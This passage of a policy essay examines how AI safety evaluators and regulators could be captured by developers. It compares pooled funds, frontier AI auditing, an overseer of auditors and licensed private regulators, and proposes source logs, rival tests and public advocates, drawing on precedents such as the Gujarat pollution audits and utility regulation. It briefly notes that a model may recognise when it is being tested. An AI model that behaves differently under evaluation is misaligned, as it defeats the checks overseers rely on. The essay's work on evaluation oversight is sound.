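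The colleges' repeat visits are harder to copy for AI. Two teams with the same instruments can measure the particles leaving a chimney and compare the result with the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no such unit for how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Results also vary with the evaluator's skill and with whether the model recognises the test, and the developer may have changed the model before the second team tests it. An overseer could solve the last problem by making developers keep a copy of each version they submit for evaluation.

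Repeating a test also does not expose its blind spots. Duflo and colleagues considered a form of this problem when they found many reported pollution readings just under the state's limits. The state might have been captured and set the limits where factories could narrowly comply. They could rule this out only because they also had readings from the colleges, which neither the factories nor the auditors controlled, and those did not cluster just under the limits. An AI regulator could not make this check if its only measure of danger came from developers.

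Random checks also deter less when there is little to check. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20% chance of a second visit. The chance that the colleges check at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%.

An evaluator who softens one finding about one model would face only a 20% chance of having part of that evaluation repeated. Because there are so few frontier developers, an overseer would have to repeat part of nearly every evaluation to have a similar effect.

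### Four designs

The main proposals for AI use different parts of the Gujarat reform, and only the pooled fund would stop developers from choosing their evaluators.

| Design | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who licenses evaluators | Who can impose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund; perhaps donors | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later | The fund, mainly by dropping an evaluator |
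| Frontier AI auditing | The developer, for now | Usually the developer, until someone finds a better model | A new accreditation programme | The accreditation programme |
| Overseer on the accounting model | The developer | The developer pays the auditor; a compulsory levy pays the overseer | The overseer | The overseer, against auditors |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government | Private regulators, against developers; the government, against private regulators |

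### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest developers at the time. They compare this to what a big American company pays its financial auditors. A single $50 million contribution would be five times CAISSI's annual budget.

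The fund would prevent developers from replacing assessors they disliked. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would do the same through a federal body. But developers could still influence the tests, because the fund would keep a list of approved methods and write its requirements with input from industry, academia and nonprofits. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. A fund that started this way could easily adopt the Forum's reports on testing, including the advice to give assessors only the information they need.

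Access would remain a weak point. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have enough access and that companies should face sanctions for retaliating, but they propose no law requiring developers to contribute or open their systems. Without one, a developer could stop paying after a bad report.

Their model is TÜV, the German inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The boiler owners had a strong reason to pay for honest inspections because an explosion would wreck their property. An AI developer may bear much less of the damage if a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital.

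### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is more detailed about access and methods. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

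Readers would know how far to trust an audit from its assurance level, on a scale of 1 to 4. Level 1 is the best current practice. At Level 2, which the most advanced developers should reach soon, auditors would see more and rely less on the company's word. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to conduct a Level 3 or 4 audit.

Auditors would choose their own metrics and could widen an audit as problems emerged. They could register their methods before seeing the results, and developers would promise not to train models on the test material. If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. These terms would remove much of a developer's control over the test.

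Companies would keep some influence, because auditors would judge each one partly against its own safety policies and the industry's best practices. Brundage and colleagues would add criteria from outside experts where these standards fell short. They acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are yet detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

They also recognise that payment by the developer is a problem, and call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic were still choosing their own evaluators. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with five frontier developers as equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need ten equal clients to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also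 have other kinds of business.

Many of the auditors' staff would probably still come from developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let people who had recently left a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. They concede that a lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor who did the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which would at least put a named person's reputation at risk.

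The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits, though according to the paper, being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company.

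The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. Public companies and brokers must fund the board, so they cannot withhold money after a harsh inspection. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, a requirement Congress declined to adopt.

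According to the board's staff, auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many of the audits they inspect because those audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Other evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that did not let the board inspect them. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups of auditors may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors knew that someone might repeat their work.

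Auditors have also corrupted the inspections. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, and between 2015 and 2017 its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. They reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. If nobody had found out, KPMG's better inspection results would have looked like evidence that its work was improving. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating in training exams.

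An AI board with similar powers could read evidence that the public cannot, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and could ask why an evaluator had dropped a finding. But it would have to judge evaluators by a standard approved by the government. If officials took that standard from developers, it might be weak, and the board would then only be checking that evaluators had applied it correctly.

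The accounting board's budget for 2025 was about $400 million, or 40 times CAISSI's. An AI board would cost much less because it would oversee far fewer auditors, but it would compete with developers for expensive specialists. It would also need lasting political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and give its work to the SEC, although Congress left this out of the final law.

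### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private organisations do much of the regulating. The government would decide what results it wanted, license private regulators that could achieve them, and require developers to hire one. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI when a version of the proposal appeared in 2023, so both have had ties to companies that would be hiring these regulators.

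One of their examples is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that even the most effective known attacks on a model's safeguards would not get it to provide such help. The government would authorize the testing company to impose requirements on developers and fine them. The experts would keep reviewing the company's performance and could suspend or revoke its licence.

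Developers could switch between licensed companies, which would therefore compete on cost and efficiency. In theory the companies would not compete on leniency, because all would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investors and engineers who would invent better ways of testing AI. They doubt that a government agency could do the same.

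A legal duty to hire a tester would give the tester firmer access than an invitation that a developer can withdraw. The government would find it harder to tell whether the tester had done its job. Hadfield and Clark also discuss self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents. Officials cannot wait for enough biological attacks to compare testing companies, so the experts would have to judge them by running or reviewing other tests. If those tests came from developers, the recursive loop would continue in the oversight of testers.

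Hadfield and Clark hope that people who have built AI systems will leave their companies to start private regulators, so some of the regulators' staff would also come from developers. They accept that two or three developers could not support a competitive market for regulators, and that governments would still need their own technical experts to supervise it.

California considered a similar scheme in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injury and property damage. Supporters now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations.

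### The case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) prefers several licensed private bodies to one government regulator. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted bills of this kind.

The argument begins with the risk that a central regulator would be captured, since it would tend to defer to better-informed companies. Groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, could also all lobby the same agency to slow the technology down. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional review everything an AI system produces in their field. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

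Ball also doubts that an agency could keep up. Governments adopt new technology slowly, and Congress has underfunded even work that both parties support. For example, the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips still relies on outdated computer systems. Companies might also share sensitive information more readily with a private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

CAISI's small budget and loss of staff support the point about money. The argument about knowledge is less convincing, because a private body would also know less than the developers it certified. Ball expects this gap to be smaller, since private bodies could specialise and make better use of AI. That may be true of their skills, but they would still depend on developers for information about unreleased models. Ball's suggestions for limiting industry influence include making staff sell their shares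 in developers, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private bodies, and capping the share of staff who come from the industry.

Ball's plan would be voluntary for developers. A developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audits could not be sued for negligence or similar wrongs when customers misused its models. To deter leniency, the government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection from such lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

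Officials might hesitate to carry out that threat. If one body certified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. A government worried about falling behind China might give the body another chance. The threat also works only if someone discovers the leniency, which requires the independent evidence that captured regulators lack.

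### Competition and leniency

Gujarat's old system had much in common with the market of private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. The state certified the auditors, factories had to hire one but could choose which, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certification. Even so, auditors sold cheap, false reports. Hadfield and Clark's plan differs in requiring the government to check results, as the engineering colleges did in the experiment. The experiment supports that requirement and shows how badly a licensing system can work without it.

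Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse of the housing market caused much of this, so the figure alone does not prove that fees corrupted the ratings. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

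More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, which became less useful for predicting defaults. Hadfield and Clark blame the rating failures of 2008 on the lack of formal government oversight and on the agencies' protection from liability for their errors. Their proposal would add government oversight, but developers would still choose and pay their evaluators.

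The Federal Aviation Administration goes further and authorises Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, later reported by a House committee, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows how hard it can be to act for a regulator while working for the company it regulates, though it does not show that pressure caused the crashes. Hadfield and Clark add that the agency's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly warned.

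The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes could also remove a source of evidence, because fewer cases against certified developers would reach discovery. A developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as one that escaped during testing, and would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. But a victim of misuse would have to prove such conduct, and the proof might be in files that the victim could obtain only through a lawsuit. Ball also offers a milder version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. More cases would go forward under that rule, though Ball expects that some developers might then refuse to join.

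## Proposals to let outsiders challenge the regulator

A licensed evaluator can confirm that a developer passed an official test but has no authority to ask why the regulator chose that test. Other designs would let outsiders ask the regulator that question, and governments already use most of them in fields such as electricity, insurance, aviation and workplace safety.

| Design | Evidence it can reach | What it can order | Who could capture it | Main cost |
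|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest group with a seat in negotiations (tripartism) | Everything the regulator has | Nothing, but it can sue | Developers, donors or political allies | Expert staff and slower negotiations |
| Funded public advocate | Evidence filed in a formal proceeding | Nothing, but it can appeal | Whoever appoints it or sets its budget | $1–2 million a year for a typical state office |
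| Inspector general or legislative auditor | Agency files and staff | Nothing; it recommends | The president or legislators | Auditors' time and technical advice |
| Source log for each official test | Whatever officials write down | Nothing by itself | Officials who leave things out | A little staff time |
| Rival test | New results from the same model | Nothing, unless the law requires a response | Whoever supplies the access or shared methods | Computing power and specialists |
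| Sunset review | The agency's record and outside testimony | The end of an agency or rule | Legislators and the lobbyists around them | Repeated reviews, and the risk of losing a good rule |
| Outsider trigger | What the outsider knows, plus the official reply | A reply or inquiry by a deadline | Companies that can afford to file often | Staff time spent on replies |

### Tripartism

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the most ambitious of these designs in *Tripartism* (1991) and developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They started from the problem that regulators and companies cooperate best when the same people meet often and have room to bargain, but these conditions also make capture and bribery easier. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in one industry, sent the same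 inspectors back, and hired from that industry. AI testing bodies fit much of this description. Rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion would reduce the risk of capture and bribery but make cooperation harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the discretion and add a third party. A public-interest group would get three rights:

1. The group and all its members can see everything the regulator can see.
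2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report, and can take the employer to court if the inspector does not. Most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along these lines.

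The argument that this makes capture more expensive comes from game theory. Suppose a company has cheated, and score the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with numbers chosen for illustration. If the regulator punishes the company, each side gets 2. If the regulator lets it go, the company gets 4 and the regulator, which cares only about the public, gets 1. An independent regulator will therefore punish. Now suppose lobbying leads the regulator to give the company's interests a weight of α and its own a weight of 1 − α. Letting the company go is then worth

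4α + 1(1 − α) = 1 + 3α,

while punishing it is still worth 2. Once α is above one-third, the regulator tolerates the cheating.

If other groups can also sue, the company has to win over every one of them, because the least sympathetic can still bring a case. With N groups, and a cost of L to win over each group or the regulator, capture pays only if the company's gain is greater than

(N + 1) × L.

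A developer that stood to gain $10 million from a weak test would profit if it had to spend $3 million on the agency alone. With three groups watching, the cost would rise to $12 million.

Ayres and Braithwaite think the cost is higher still, because some activists will refuse any offer and new groups can appear. They borrow the idea of a contestable market, in which a company with few rivals keeps its prices down because others could easily enter. A contestable guardian behaves well because its members can replace its leaders or start a competing group, provided they can see what it agreed to.

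One of the two had seen this happen on Australian standards committees in the early 1980s. The national consumer federation had the resources to join only about 50 committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still step in. Consumer groups without a seat on JTC 21, Europe's AI standards committee, could do the same if they were allowed to see the drafts.

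### Who guards the group

A group with these powers could be captured, or it could attack companies that had done nothing wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about the second danger, and argue that secrecy makes it worse. A group that cannot tell whether a company is cheating does better by suing either way, because a lawsuit wins extra concessions from an honest company and limits the damage from a dishonest one. Groups without real influence also tend to seek symbolic victories to show their members.

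The evidence they cite is mixed. The political scientist John Scholz found that American workplace safety enforcement was less effective in states where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

Somebody also has to choose the group. The article discusses letting parties name their choices in election manifestos, or giving citizens vouchers to assign to groups they trust. The group need not be a charity. Car rental companies, for example, buy so many cars that they could defend the public interest in reliable ones. For AI, hospitals and insurers that would bear the cost of a cyberattack might have the motive and the money to challenge a weak test. Many academic critics are less independent than they look, since technology companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, as Birhane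 and colleagues point out.

Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it held. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law review article on similar reforms, recommends trying them one facility at a time, where participants share some interests and representatives answer to the people they speak for. Neither condition is easy to meet for a frontier model, because it could affect people in every country.

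Tripartism also assumes that a legislature has already settled the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that writing new rules would require more than one group. Choosing an AI test falls between applying settled rules and writing new ones, because the choice can decide what a vague legal duty requires.

### Public advocates in utility regulation

The best data on outside challengers come from American electricity regulation. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created public advocates to represent consumers before the commissions that set utility prices. An advocate receives the evidence a utility files, can bring its own witnesses, and can appeal to a state court. The advocate has no vote, but the commission must justify its decision on the evidence and so cannot simply ignore what the advocate presents.

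In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois's utility commission to allow it a return of 11% on shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different method and got a substantially lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission settled on 10.045%.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied 1,349 utility rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate set allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower than those in states without one, which would cut an average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Utilities in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to face a review in a given year, probably because they put off asking for rate increases they expected the advocate to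 fight.

The study controlled for lasting differences between states, but a state that created an advocate may already have been turning against utilities. To address this, the researchers also used the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states would have an advocate, and the estimated effect grew to 0.83 points. That method works only if the politics that produce an ombudsman do not also affect electricity prices, which is doubtful. A lower return also does not prove there is less capture, since a commission can set returns too low for utilities to invest.

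Advocates also shifted costs between customers. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that the average household saved about $42 a year because advocates got prices set more in favour of households, but only about $6 because utilities earned less. The $42 estimate relies on only three states that created advocates after 1990. If it is right, factories and shops paid for most of the households' gain. An AI advocate would face similar choices between groups, such as people who fear a biological attack and people who want cheap, capable models.

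Politicians can weaken advocates as well as create them. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that Democratic state governments were more likely to set up advocates when they were unsure of re-election, apparently to protect their supporters from the next government. Later governments have sometimes acted against them. In Ohio, the governor and legislators cut the advocate's funding by almost half, and its head resigned in protest, according to E&E News' *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates*. Georgia's office was lost in the 2008 budget cuts, according to state senators cited by RMI, an energy research organisation.

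A dedicated fee only partly protects an advocate's funding. Texas charges 5.7 cents on certain insurance policies to fund an advocate for policyholders, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel, but for 2024 legislators gave the office only about 39% of the proceeds, or $1.3 million. In its *Agency Strategic Plan* (2024), the office estimates that its challenges to insurers' prices saved almost $23 for every dollar it received for this work, but it concedes that its work on the wording of policies is hard to value. An AI advocate would have the same difficulty, because the harm from a missing test doesn't appear on a bill.

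Some states instead pay private groups to take part in utility cases. Twenty had authorised such payments, according to the AI Now Institute's *Regulate Public-Utility Commissions to Ensure Meaningful Public Participation*. This makes the guardian easier to challenge, since no single office speaks for everyone. But NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, describes a programme in which groups must prove financial hardship, claim their costs after the case ends, and wait in a backlog. A small AI laboratory would struggle to pay for months of computing power on those terms.

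Congress could fund an AI advocate about as large as a typical state advocate's office for $2 million a year, a fifth of what the Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives. The advocate would also need a formal proceeding to take part in, but the centre can adopt a test without holding one.

### Inspectors general and legislative auditors

An auditor of the agency can find documents that an advocate would not know to request. The *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's inspector general has authority over the department's AI testing centre and must keep both the commerce secretary and Congress informed of problems. Inspectors general can also subpoena private companies' documents for an audit, so in principle an inspector general could compare a developer's internal notes on a test with what the developer told the centre.

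Someone would have to make this a priority, because the centre's $10 million is less than 0.1% of the department's roughly $11 billion budget, and an auditor looking for wasted money would start elsewhere. The inspector general also has limited job security. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Commerce inspector general's office had only an acting head in December 2025, according to its *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025).

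The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president does not directly control it. It has already audited another technology programme at the Commerce Department, which provides semiconductor subsidies. According to ExecutiveGov, the GAO checked the department's records against the law and urged the department to set a timetable for re-establishing a technology centre and advisory committee. The GAO gives a request from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as one from the chair, so the party in power cannot easily block an audit.

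Such an audit would go further than a legislator's letter. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and asked why it had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship by Chinese models (Khanna (2026)), but the department could decide how much detail to give in its answer.

Neither auditor can overturn a decision. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists recommendations that the department has not carried out, which at least keeps officials from forgetting them. The GAO counts about three-quarters of its recommendations as implemented within four years. That figure includes changes agencies would have made anyway, and it does not measure capture.

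An experiment in Indonesia gives stronger evidence that audits change officials' behaviour. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects and told some villages that the chance of a government audit had risen from about 4% to 100%. In those villages, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. This counts somewhat against relying on participation alone, though the villagers had none of the legal powers that tripartism would give a group. Olken's engineers could dig up a road and measure the materials, but an auditor of AI tests would first have to know what a good test looks like.

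### Reasons and source logs

Auditors and advocates could work faster if agencies recorded where their tests came from. A source log would show who supplied a test, which version the agency received, who asked for each later change, and which alternatives staff tried. A duty to give reasons would also require the agency to explain why the test was good enough.

A 1993 executive order already requires American agencies to keep a similar log, but only of changes to draft rules suggested by the White House's regulatory review office. When the GAO checked 122 rules in 1998, it found complete public records for only about a quarter of them. The European Parliament now requires members who draft its reports to list the lobbyists who gave them input, but the list does not show who proposed which sentence.

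Both examples suggest that a log needs a penalty for omissions. A legislature could specify that a test has no legal effect until its log is complete. The log would also need to be kept outside the agency. The Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the page had disappeared within a week.

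The international network of AI institutes has in effect drafted part of the form in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide advises anyone who borrows a test to document what the test is said to measure, how accurate that claim is, who else has used the test, and whether models may have trained on its questions. A regulator that followed this advice and published the answers would give outsiders most of what they need to criticise its choice of test. The guide does not cover who stood to gain from the test, so legislators would have to add that question.

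### Rival tests

Someone reading a log may find that nobody checked a test for a weakness, but someone still has to run a better test. Aviation has a precedent for asking a foreign regulator to do this. European officials had largely relied on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. They carried out their own review and test flights only after two crashes, too late to prevent either. They cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the Americans, with some requirements of their own.

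The American and British AI institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. The network's ten members could make this routine by having one institute retest a sample of another's results. To expose a blind spot in the first institute's tests, the second would have to design its own tasks before seeing the first's. The network's guide is little help because it covers existing tests that a computer can mark and leaves out how to build new ones, how to test agents on long tasks, and how to measure whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. Official tests of cyberattack and biological weapons risks are most likely to need those methods.

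The second institute would also need the same version of the model. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but other members, like a domestic panel of academics, would generally have to ask the developer whose test they suspected. Retesting is also expensive. METR valued the computing for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in at about $400,000, or 4% of the American testing centre's annual budget.

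### Sunset reviews

Under a sunset law, an agency or rule ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Texas reviews most of its agencies this way, usually every 12 years, and has closed or merged dozens of them. The number of closures does not measure how much capture the reviews prevented, since an industry that has captured an agency may campaign to save it.

A review can also threaten the watchdog. In 2008 the staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission recommended abolishing the state's insurance advocate and moving its work into the insurance department, the body it was supposed to challenge. The commission declined to do either, according to Insurance Journal (2008).

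For AI, it would make more sense to put an expiry date on each test than on the agency, since tests go out of date quickly. If an official test lapsed after 12 months, the agency would have to compare it with newer ones to readopt it. However, the agency could miss the deadline and have no test at all, which a developer might prefer. The law could avoid this by making developers pass the two strictest available tests until the agency decided.

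### Rights to start an inquiry

Outsiders who find a weakness need a way to make officials answer. They can go to court or to the European Ombudsman, but courts have strict rules about which cases they hear, and the Ombudsman has no binding powers. Britain's "super-complaint" procedure is quicker and lets designated consumer groups complain about a market to the competition authority, which must publish a response within 90 days. In 2005 Citizens Advice, a charity, complained about insurance that banks sold alongside loans. The complaint led to an investigation, and about six years later the regulator banned banks from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan.

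Under EU environmental law, environmental groups can ask an EU institution to reconsider a decision that they think breaks that law. The institution must reply within 22 weeks, and if it refuses, the group can challenge the refusal in the EU's courts. The AI Act has no equivalent. It lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, but not about the AI Office itself.

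Companies would also use rights to challenge the regulator, perhaps more than anyone else. The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets people ask an American agency to correct information it has published. The Washington Post examined the first 20 months of petitions and found 39 with potentially broad effects, 32 of them from industry. A hospital group could use the same law to challenge a report by the Commerce Department's testing centre that understated a danger, but only if the centre had published the report. Courts have also generally refused to enforce the Act.

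### One test under all these designs

Take again the hypothetical rule that exempts AI models from further checks if they score below a threshold on a developer's test of cyberattack skills. The test misses attacks that last several days. Today an outsider might learn the test's name and little else. With the designs combined, a challenge could go like this:

1. The public sees the test's origin on the day the agency adopts it. The log names the developer and shows that staff tried no alternative.
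2. A foreign institute reruns the assessment on the same version of the model and adds a five-day attack. The model scores below the official threshold but completes the attack.
3. The public advocate files that result as an objection, and the agency has 90 days to respond with reasons.
4. If the agency keeps the test, the advocate can appeal. If the appeal fails or takes too long, the test still expires after 12 months.
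5. An inspector general examines whether staff knew about the weakness, and can demand the developer's notes.

The second step is the most fragile, because without a rival result the advocate has only a suspicion. The developer could prevent a retest by refusing access, so the law would have to make the exemption conditional on cooperation. If the foreign institute found nothing wrong, the agency would have much better grounds than it has now for trusting the developer's test.

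The appeal in the fourth step is harder to arrange in America than in Europe. Congress cannot give everyone the right to sue in federal court, because the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show an injury. State utility advocates avoid this problem by appealing to state courts. The expiry date is therefore important in its own right, because it forces a new decision even when nobody can bring a case to court, though it doesn't guarantee that the decision will be good.

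### Secrecy, delay and scarce experts

Governments have good reasons to hide some tests. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Published questions could also end up in a model's training data. But an agency can usually reveal who wrote a test without revealing its questions. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor could later confirm which version the agency used.

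A few outsiders could get security clearance to see the questions themselves. America's secret surveillance court has done something like this since 2015, when Congress told it to keep a list of cleared outside experts, mostly lawyers, who can argue against the government. They see classified material but cannot discuss it in public. Similar advocates could tell an agency that its cyber test was too narrow, but the public would have to trust that they had tried. This would also abandon the tripartite idea that every member can check what the group agreed to.

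Delay is a stronger objection, because opponents of a rule can use a review to stall it. The US Environmental Protection Agency published a draft assessment of formaldehyde's dangers in 2010. A National Academies panel criticised the draft's methods the next year, with some justification, and the agency did not finish the assessment until 2024. AI regulation has less time, since a frontier model may be obsolete within months. An AI agency should therefore keep using a disputed test while it considers the objection, and add the alternative test in the meantime if that test's result looks alarming. Developers could then not suspend a strict test by challenging it, though they could still file challenges to burden competitors with extra testing.

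The shortage of specialists limits every design. An advocate, a panel and a foreign institute would all recruit from the pool that already supplies developers, METR and government testing bodies, and if they all hired the same kind of person, they might overlook the same things. Challengers do benefit from the fact that finding a flaw in a test takes fewer people than building one. A single model that passes the official test and then carries out the attack is enough to show the flaw. Researchers can look for such cases in open models without asking any developer for access, and a hospital's security staff may know more about real attacks than the people who wrote the test.
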